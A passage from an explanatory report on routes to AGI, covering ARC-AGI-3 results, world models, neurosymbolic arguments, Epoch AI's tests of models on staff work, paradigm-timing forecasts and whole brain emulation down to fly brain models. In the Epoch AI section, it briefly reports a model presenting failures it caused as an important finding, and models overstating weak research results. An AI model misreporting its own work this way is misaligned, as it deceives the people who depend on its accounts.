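The next version replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and what its goal is, and then plan. People could solve every game. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.5%. Two slightly newer models also did badly, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes some of their failures to incorrect assumptions about how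 the games worked.

GPT-6 Astra then nearly completed the test in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 62.7% with standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. The top score rose to 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

With OpenAI's software, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard software, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped far more than doing extra reasoning, and its own notes must have left out something useful.

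Astra also learned the games from very little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With OpenAI's software and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines. Some difference in cost remains. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

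This is strong evidence that networks can learn quickly in an unfamiliar situation. But ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike most of the world. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account how much a system knew and had practised beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and may have been trained on similar games, since some of ARC-AGI-3's are public. Although it learned the games efficiently, its training was extremely inefficient by human standards, and scaling hasn't obviously improved that.

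### World models and V-JEPA 2

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. LeCun thinks predicting words is a poor way to get one. He thinks predicting every pixel of a video isn't much better, because it wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out the unpredictable details.

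Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, applies this idea to video and then to controlling a robot arm:

1. An encoder network turns video into lists of numbers, called representations. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with parts of each clip hidden.
2. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Training reduces the difference between these estimates and the representations that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the whole clip. Using a slow copy helps to prevent a cheat, in which the encoder gives every clip the same representation and so makes prediction trivial.
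3. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the current scene and a movement of the arm, it predicts the representation of the next scene.
4. To use the robot, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program imagines many short sequences of movements and looks for the one that minimises |ẑ − z*|, where ẑ is the representation it expects to reach and z* is the representation of the photograph.
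5. The arm makes the first movement of that sequence, the camera records what happened, and the program plans again.

In laboratories that weren't in its training data, the robot picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them successfully 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object, but it needed extra photographs of the intermediate stages. The result shows that a network can learn something useful about physical cause and effect mostly by watching, with only a little robot data. This is still far from the planning LeCun wants, in which a system could break a goal such as entering a new market into steps.

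Other companies build world models that generate video. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an environment that an agent can explore for a few minutes. World Labs, a start-up that makes a similar system, admits that such output shows "what a viewer would see, not what is". The head of another start-up, quoted in Transformer, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2.

Language models appear able to build world models, at least for simple environments with a few exact rules. Astra built them for ARC-AGI-3 in its own compact notation. ARC Prize gives examples such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving parts of a mechanism in order. The evidence is weaker for physical tasks. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, which tests whether agents can work out how to build structures from blocks. Agents based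 on models available by March 2026 got some of the blocks into place but usually failed to learn the skills that the hard tasks required.

The researchers suspect that the main problem was poor exploration, both in what the agents tried and in what they thought of trying. If so, a better world model wouldn't be enough, because an agent also has to choose informative experiments. Astra is much better at exploring games than the models they tested, so it might do better here too.

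### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't learn rules reliably. In one of his examples, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers such as 0010 and 1100, all of them even, so they end in 0. When the network is then given 1111, it outputs 1110, because it learned to make the last digit 0. A person would notice the rule "repeat whatever you see" and apply it to any number.

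Modern language models can copy odd numbers, but a similar weakness persisted for a long time. GPT-4, for example, had learned the rule for decoding ciphers but applied it inconsistently, doing much better when the message was a likely sentence. Marcus has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols, such as logical formulas or computer code.

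Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist whose start-up Unreasonable Labs is building such a system, thinks language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. Cao compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however densely it is woven. In Cao's view, the mind works by continually updating a graph of concepts, which a network with fixed weights can't do.

The company's early demonstration doesn't show much. When asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, its system suggested layers covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced something similar that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing work on such structures for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't produce new ideas,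 unless "truly new" means a standard that most human mathematicians don't meet either.

Marcus's narrower point about reliability has held up better. The Riemann proof was trustworthy because Lean, a symbolic system, checked every step. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for the ARC games, including a maze solver to which it added separate programs for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Larger networks turned out to be good at using the symbolic tools that programmers already had. A network that writes and runs programs is a neurosymbolic system of a kind, but nobody had to design its concepts or build a logic engine into its structure.

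### Can the models do Epoch AI's work?

Most of these tests isolate one ability, whereas a job combines many, often with unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the result. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work. In the October version, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders checked the work against requirements like those the organisation applies to its employees, and a model had to meet all of them to pass.

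Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with an average of 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so this doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automating the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, still produced a cluttered chart.

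*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

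The score of zero passes exaggerates the models' weakness. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always make them look like failures. The tasks also come from one small research organisation. The mistakes are still revealing, because a competent colleague would have noticed most of them by rechecking the result.

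Models also judged their own work poorly in a test of research ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

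The business professor Ethan Mollick is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is almost there. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, and that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or fabrications. This fits Epoch AI's results quite well, since a model can be expert at many tasks and still not notice that its experiment was broken.

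### Three conclusions that critics run together

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers about whether scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. TechSpot reported that 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and added that the performance of leading models had plateaued. Performance has since improved, but this doesn't show that the 76% were wrong. As well as scaling up their models, developers made much heavier use of reinforcement learning and gave models longer reasoning, better memory and more tools.

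Someone who thought language models needed one more training trick would have given the same answer to the survey question as someone who thought AI had to start again by copying the mind. There are at least three claims here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that more scale won't be enough. This is probably true if "scale" means only more text, more weights and more computation. OpenAI's software raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% without making the network any bigger, though this also shows that the changes needed beyond scale might be small.

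LeCun goes further and says AGI needs another kind of neural network. Even some of the companies that have gained most from transformers are looking for alternatives. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. The newsletter Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests it passes information through some layers more than once. If so, some of its improvement may have come from a change in design. A new kind of network need not resemble a human mind. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers, and differs mainly in what it learns to predict.

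The strongest claim is that AGI needs human-like structure, such as Cao's graph of concepts. A gap in current models can't establish this, since there may be several ways to fill it. Saved text has made up for models' missing memory, and code for their unreliable reasoning. Some critics of scaling even want AI to become less human. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, has raised over $1 billion for a start-up that aims to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, not by imitating human data. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at DeepMind, thinks people may just be better at learning what matters in a human world, an advantage that wouldn't help much with predicting how a protein folds.

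### Would a new paradigm take long?

Even if AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, it need not be far off, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The transformer appeared nine years ago and modern deep learning about sixteen, so he asks how long the field should expect to wait for another advance as important as either.

Alexander's answer uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose that T years have passed since the last advance, and that the present is equally likely to be any point in the gap between that advance and the next. Then

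P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

For an advance like the transformer, T is 9, so the formula gives a 25% chance of waiting three years or less and a 50% chance of waiting nine years or less. For an advance like deep learning, the figures are about five and sixteen years. Alexander points out that even people who expect language models to become AGI often think it will take three to five years, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI soon.

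The forecast for the next few years doesn't depend much on Lindy's Law. If such advances came at random, nine years apart on average, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%. Lindy's Law matters much more for the chance of a long wait. It gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance like the transformer, while the random model gives 5%. Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected a nine-year wait, and the actual wait was 34 years. Many people would add the spread of backpropagation in 1986 to the list, which would shorten that wait.

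A bigger problem is that the formula predicts an advance of a certain size, which may not be the one AGI requires. If the next big advance has an even chance of being the right one, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two such advances, the wait is probably longer. On the other hand, the field has far more researchers than it did in 2017, and AI can increasingly help them. Alexander thinks both should speed up progress. This is plausible, although the models' poor results at inventing a new training method suggest that AI's help is still limited.

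The argument therefore shows that a missing paradigm does not guarantee a long wait, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a short one.

Alexander also expects little delay between discovering a new paradigm and using it at full scale. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up, and companies now have the computers to do that. His argument holds if the new approach can learn from data the companies already have. World models need more than text, and the most useful data for them, first-person video of ordinary tasks, is so scarce that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

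## How would a human brain be copied into software, and what would it take?

Whole brain emulation would copy a system that already has general intelligence, including any ingredients nobody has identified. So people who think scaled networks lack something wouldn't have to identify it first. But emulation requires an enormous amount of measurement, which neuroscientists have come close to achieving only for very small animals.

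### Copying a mind without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They argue that engineers would have to understand the brain's parts but not the mind as a whole. Engineers would need a database of the parts and their connections, plus rules that give each part's next state from its present state and inputs. If the database and rules were correct, memory and reasoning should appear when the program ran, even if nobody could explain how.

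Software that emulates an old games console works in a similar way. If a programmer reproduces what each instruction of the console's processor does, the software can run the console's games without the programmer knowing how they were written. The programmer can also ignore the voltages inside the chips, because small changes in voltage don't alter the ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and assume the brain has it too, so that above some level of detail a model can replace the finer workings with a summary of their effects. Chip designers create this separation on purpose, but no evolutionary pressure favoured it in brains. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

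They also accept that researchers need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and to test the result. This is a significant concession, because researchers can't tell whether a database is complete without knowing what belongs in it.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. The table gives the roadmap's memory and processing estimates for running a human brain in real time, and includes only the levels that have both.

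| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Also voltages and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
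| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected something between levels 4 and 6 to be enough. The processing power needed increases ten-million-fold across that range. The individual figures are also rough. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second. That comes to 10^19 operations a second, ten times the figure in its table. The fastest scientific supercomputers passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022.

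### Recording a living brain

The first measurements have to come from a living brain, since dead tissue shows how neurons connect but not how they fire. Electrodes can time each pulse to the millisecond, but they detect only nearby cells. Calcium imaging covers many more cells. Researchers modify an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and then film the glow through a microscope. But the glow changes slowly, and most of these recordings take only 1 to 30 images a second, so they miss many pulses. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage. In one zebrafish larva, researchers used them to follow at least a quarter of the brain's neurons at more than 200 images a second.

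According to the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Species | Neurons | Most recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half | Whole nervous system, several times |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished |
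| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Roughly the upper third of the brain | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million (1.4%) | 1 mm³ (0.2%), mostly not proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | 1 mm³ (0.00007%), mostly not proofread |

The human figure comes from patients whose doctors inserted a fine probe for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. It is unlikely to grow as the others have, because calcium imaging requires genetic modification and brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 mm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

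Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer most of what the neurons do from how they look after death. This is partly possible. In 2021, a team led by Holler measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses and found that size reliably predicted strength. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for all the other properties of a neuron that a model needs to include.

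### Slicing, imaging and tracing

Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. The standard method uses electron microscopes, which can show far smaller things than light microscopes can:

1. At the time of death, technicians pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure.
2. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Some machines instead shave off even thinner layers and photograph each newly exposed surface.
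3. An electron microscope images every section. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, so each point in the image should cover only 10 to 20.
4. Software lines up the images, and neural networks trace each cell from one section to the next and mark the synapses.
5. People proofread the result, rejoining neurons that the software broke apart and separating those it merged.

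Proofreading takes so long because rare errors add up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes an error at one crossing in 100,000, it follows the whole axon correctly only about 61% of the time, since 0.99999^50,000 ≈ 0.61. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower part of the spinal cord.

Proofreading the fly brain took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron. Correcting just the nearby branches of one of the more difficult cortical axons in a mouse takes a person around 40 hours. Software may soon do most of this work. PATHFINDER, a system described in 2025, reportedly increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images, though Zanichelli and colleagues want to see whether it does as well on other data.

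Even if proofreading were free, the brain would still have to be imaged. The best electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can sustain about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. At 10 nanometres per voxel, twenty of these microscopes would take four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels at that resolution, which would take one microscope roughly 190,000 years to image. The images would take up more than two billion terabytes, although researchers have compressed similar ones 128-fold without making them harder to trace.

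### What electron microscopy misses

Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape but little of its chemistry. A modeller also needs to know which neurotransmitter each neuron releases and which receptors and ion channels it has, because these help determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, and how strongly.

Expansion microscopy can supply some of this. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so researchers enlarge the tissue. They soak it in chemicals that form a gel, attach its molecules to the gel and add water, which makes the gel and tissue swell evenly. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, objects that were 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart. They can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, so the same images show both wiring and chemistry.

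In 2025, a team led by Tavakoli used this method, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. They could also tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Imaging a cube a tenth of a millimetre across took six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. But the microscope was a standard, fairly cheap model, and a laboratory could run many at once or use faster optics.

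Molecular barcodes can help with the tracing problem. E11 Bio, a research organisation, uses viruses to give mouse neurons the genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. In principle, 2^18 (about 262,000) combinations are possible. If a section is damaged, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap instead of following the axon through it. In one test, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

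Barcodes would be hard to use in a person because neurons must make the barcode proteins while alive. The person would first need gene therapy that reached almost every neuron, but one of the better viruses that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Protein labels don't require gene therapy because researchers add them after death.

### From a map to a running model

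A wiring map can't run until someone decides how each neuron should respond to its inputs. One of the simplest models in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

V is the cell's voltage and V₀ its resting voltage. I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

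A neuron might have a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a τ of 10 milliseconds. If R × I is 20 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −45 and crosses the threshold after about 14 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 72 times a second. At 16 millivolts it fires about 36 times a second, and at 14 it never fires. A modest error in R can therefore stop a simulated neuron from firing, and a map made from dead tissue doesn't show R directly.

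This model takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. Models that simulate individual types of ion channel can take more than a thousand. Dividing the cell into compartments multiplies that number, though two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes.

Modellers then fit the unknown values by running the model, comparing it with recordings and adjusting it to reduce the difference, much as a training program adjusts the weights of an artificial network. Recordings alone are usually consistent with several answers. If neurons A and B always fire together, for example, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can settle this in animals with optogenetics, which uses an added gene to make a neuron respond to light. They switch on A and see whether B follows, which nobody can currently do in a living human brain.

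For general intelligence, the model's synapses also have to change with experience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires a minimal emulation to model about 95% of the neurons (the survey itself uses 90%), each in at least as much detail as in the equation above, and to include an accurate map of the synapses. This standard doesn't mention learning, so a model could meet it and still have the same weakness as a language model with fixed weights.

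Finally, the model needs a real or simulated body to provide sensory input and carry out movements. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough to act on, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They estimate that simulating a detailed body and a realistic environment would take less than 10^15 operations a second in total, at most a thousandth of what the brain would need at level 4. An adequate body should be enough for AGI, provided the emulated brain can learn to use it. Some writers think a person's identity depends on the original body, including its hormones, but AGI doesn't require anyone's identity to survive.

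### Trillions of dollars, or billions

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of the roundworm's wiring, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

and at $1 per neuron it would cost $86 billion. A short summary of the survey, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects that the price will fall to about $1 by 2030.

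A price per neuron can be misleading because neurons vary so much in size. Proofreading one difficult mouse neuron costs $400 or more, and human neurons are no easier. But about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, so most human neurons must be small.

Imaging costs depend on volume. Zanichelli and colleagues put the running cost of an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the lower figure, imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would cost about $1.7 trillion, not including the cost of tracing neurons. At 20 nanometres, the coarsest resolution that most specialists accept, the brain would contain an eighth as many voxels and imaging would cost about $210 billion. Reaching $1 per neuron would therefore take much cheaper imaging as well as automatic proofreading.

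### Why data matter more than processors

A powerful enough computer looks easier to get than the map. According to estimates on the survey's website, simulating a mouse brain would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and simulating a human brain would take 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10^19 operations a second. One of the best AI chips of 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold a mouse brain and 3,500 to 10,000 could hold a human one. The largest AI data centres have far more chips than that. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder than doing the arithmetic. The processing estimates are also uncertain, since the website lists 5 to 10 × 10^15 operations a second for a mouse brain and the survey lists 10^14.

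A team led by Lu has run a model with 86 billion neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The wiring came from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 mm across, each containing an average of about two million neurons. The scans showed roughly how strongly the cubes were connected, and the program filled in the individual connections at random. After fitting, the model's overall activity resembled a person's brain scans fairly well, although nobody suggests that it can think.

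That is good evidence for the summary's main conclusion that better brain models require better data, not faster computers or cleverer algorithms. Researchers particularly lack activity recordings and wiring maps from the same animal's brain.

However, this conclusion depends on the level of detail. An emulation at level 4 is within reach of existing hardware. If the model had to track small molecules, at level 6, it would need a million times more processing power than the website's estimate, and hardware would again be a serious obstacle.

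### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, tried to model the cortex of rats without a wiring map, since none existed. Its researchers placed model neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, connected them wherever their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until the totals matched those in real tissue. Their largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its activity matches several recordings from living animals, including responses to the movement of a whisker.

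The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" rather than one based on any actual wiring. Different combinations of settings can also produce similar activity, so matching some recordings doesn't show that the model produces that activity the way the brain does.

Frégnac's first point matters less for AGI than for copying a person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which can do and learn what people typically can, from an emulation of one individual, and treat the generic one as easier. A statistically typical human brain might be enough for a generic emulation. But nobody knows which statistical properties a brain needs in order to think, and a newborn's brain with typical wiring would still need years of experience.

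Markram said in 2009 that a human brain could be built in software within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the much larger Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to lead. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its narrow aims and its management. The project changed its leadership and moved towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and had not simulated a human brain.

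### Rating models by their measurements

Missing data can be filled in so many ways that the number of neurons in a model is a poor guide to its quality. In September 2026, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues proposed rating models by the measurements behind them instead. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains that their "measurement-defined emulation scale" is based on how fine and complete the measurements are, and whether researchers can keep updating them as the brain changes.

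Lu's 86-billion-neuron model would presumably rank low on fineness despite its size, which makes the scale a sensible corrective to headlines about neuron counts. But the scale can't replace tests of behaviour, because it rates what goes into a model, and a model built from excellent measurements could still behave wrongly.

Zhang's team wants to build "digital twins" of living people by combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and a whole-brain MRI scan. Such a twin might help a doctor predict how a disease will progress, but it wouldn't contain the accurate map of synapses that Zanichelli and colleagues require. The team also emphasizes updating the twin with new measurements, but the only methods that can produce such a map require slicing the brain, so it can't be measured again.

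### Which biological details matter?

Zanichelli and colleagues list several features of the brain that most models leave out and that an emulation may or may not need:

- Glia are brain cells other than neurons. Some of them change their activity along with nearby neurons, for instance when a mouse recalls something frightening.
- Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond, often over a wide area and for a long time. The mouse brain contains hundreds of small signalling proteins, while researchers have working sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators of any kind.
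- Gap junctions are direct electrical links between cells. They are only about 2 nanometres across, and wiring maps often miss them.

Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on wiring maps at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what would be "good enough". Brown's colleague Davy Deng argues that a wiring diagram isn't enough by itself, because scientists have had one for the roundworm for decades and still can't emulate its brain.

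That failure is suggestive, but it could also be due to a lack of effort, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In 2023, a team led by Randi ran a more direct test, stimulating neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watching the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Even a perfect model of the wiring would get those responses wrong.

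To find out which details matter, Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring everything they can in a worm, a fish larva and a fly, and building models that include all the measured features. Researchers could then remove one feature at a time and see whether the model still behaved like the animal. According to the summary, such a project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost an estimated few hundred million dollars. That is far less than it would cost to map a human brain at the wrong level of detail.

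Some of the answers might not apply to people. Few of the worm's neurons fire pulses as human neurons do, and the worm relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses, so a feature that is essential in a worm could be unnecessary in a person. The reverse is also possible, and harder to discover, because nobody can record enough of a human brain to check.

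## Do the worm and fly models built so far behave like the animals?

If a wiring map and a simple model of a neuron are enough to copy a brain, this should be apparent first in small animals. Researchers have been modelling the roundworm for decades, and since 2024 they have also been able to simulate a whole fly brain. Some of these models crawl, feed or walk convincingly. But you can't tell from a video whether a model's movements come from the copied wiring or from something its builders added.

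### Decades of roundworm models

The first map of the roundworm's wiring had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, but modellers now have complete maps.

The international OpenWorm project set out to simulate the entire worm, including its soft body moving through fluid (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). A 2018 overview with the same main title described the hope that biologists would one day delete connections in the simulation and see what changed, before or alongside work on real worms.

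Several models can produce the worm's basic movements. *Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) converted simulated neural activity into muscle forces and fed the body's movements back to the neurons. The simulated worm crawled forwards and backwards and turned, but only when the researchers stimulated precise combinations of neurons. This may well be how the animal works, but it also means the researchers had to find the inputs that produced the right movement.

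Other models never move. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes one with all 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, and 6,702 synapses. The researchers stimulated touch-sensitive neurons and counted the worm as crawling if most of the neurons associated with crawling became strongly active.

A more recent model combines the worm's brain, muscles and surroundings, and the 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that it could replace some experiments on live worms. That seems premature because signals in the living worm often don't follow its wiring, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, found a similar mismatch between its model and measured data. Different groups of neurons fired in sync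 in each, though the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of neurons weren't identical.

Some modellers now use those measurements as a test. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time, as Randi's team did with living ones, and compares the two sets of responses. The model covers only a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards, but this test is much harder than reproducing crawling, because the model has to get each neuron's effect on the others right.

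### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet the best-known model of its brain is simpler than many worm models. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose input is a quantity g:

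τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + g

The resting voltage V₀ is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 and τ is 20 milliseconds. When a neuron that connects to the cell fires, g changes after a short delay by

w = ± (number of synapses between the two cells) × 0.275 millivolts

and then fades away over several milliseconds. The sign is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, which software had predicted from the appearance of its synapses.

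Suppose one neuron connects to another through 100 excitatory synapses. A single pulse raises g by 27.5 millivolts, but g fades so quickly that the receiving cell's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The cell fires only when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, so one pulse is not enough. A second pulse 10 milliseconds later would make it fire.

The synapse counts come from the wiring map, and nearly all the other values come from earlier research. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275, setting it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar.

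At that level of sugar input, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

The researchers then compared the model with living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis didn't extend |
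|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time because most types have no effect. The model's predictions of extension are more informative. It made 11 of them, of which 10 were correct, and it found 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension.

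Researchers also tested the model by silencing neurons in living flies. The model predicted that flies need six types of neuron to respond normally to water, and silencing five of these types, one at a time, made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis. The model also predicted that five other types wouldn't matter, and four of them didn't.

Some correct predictions were surprising. Researchers thought one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a cell on which it has 78 synapses, apparently because other neurons inhibit that cell. This was also correct, and could not have been predicted from the number of synapses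 alone.

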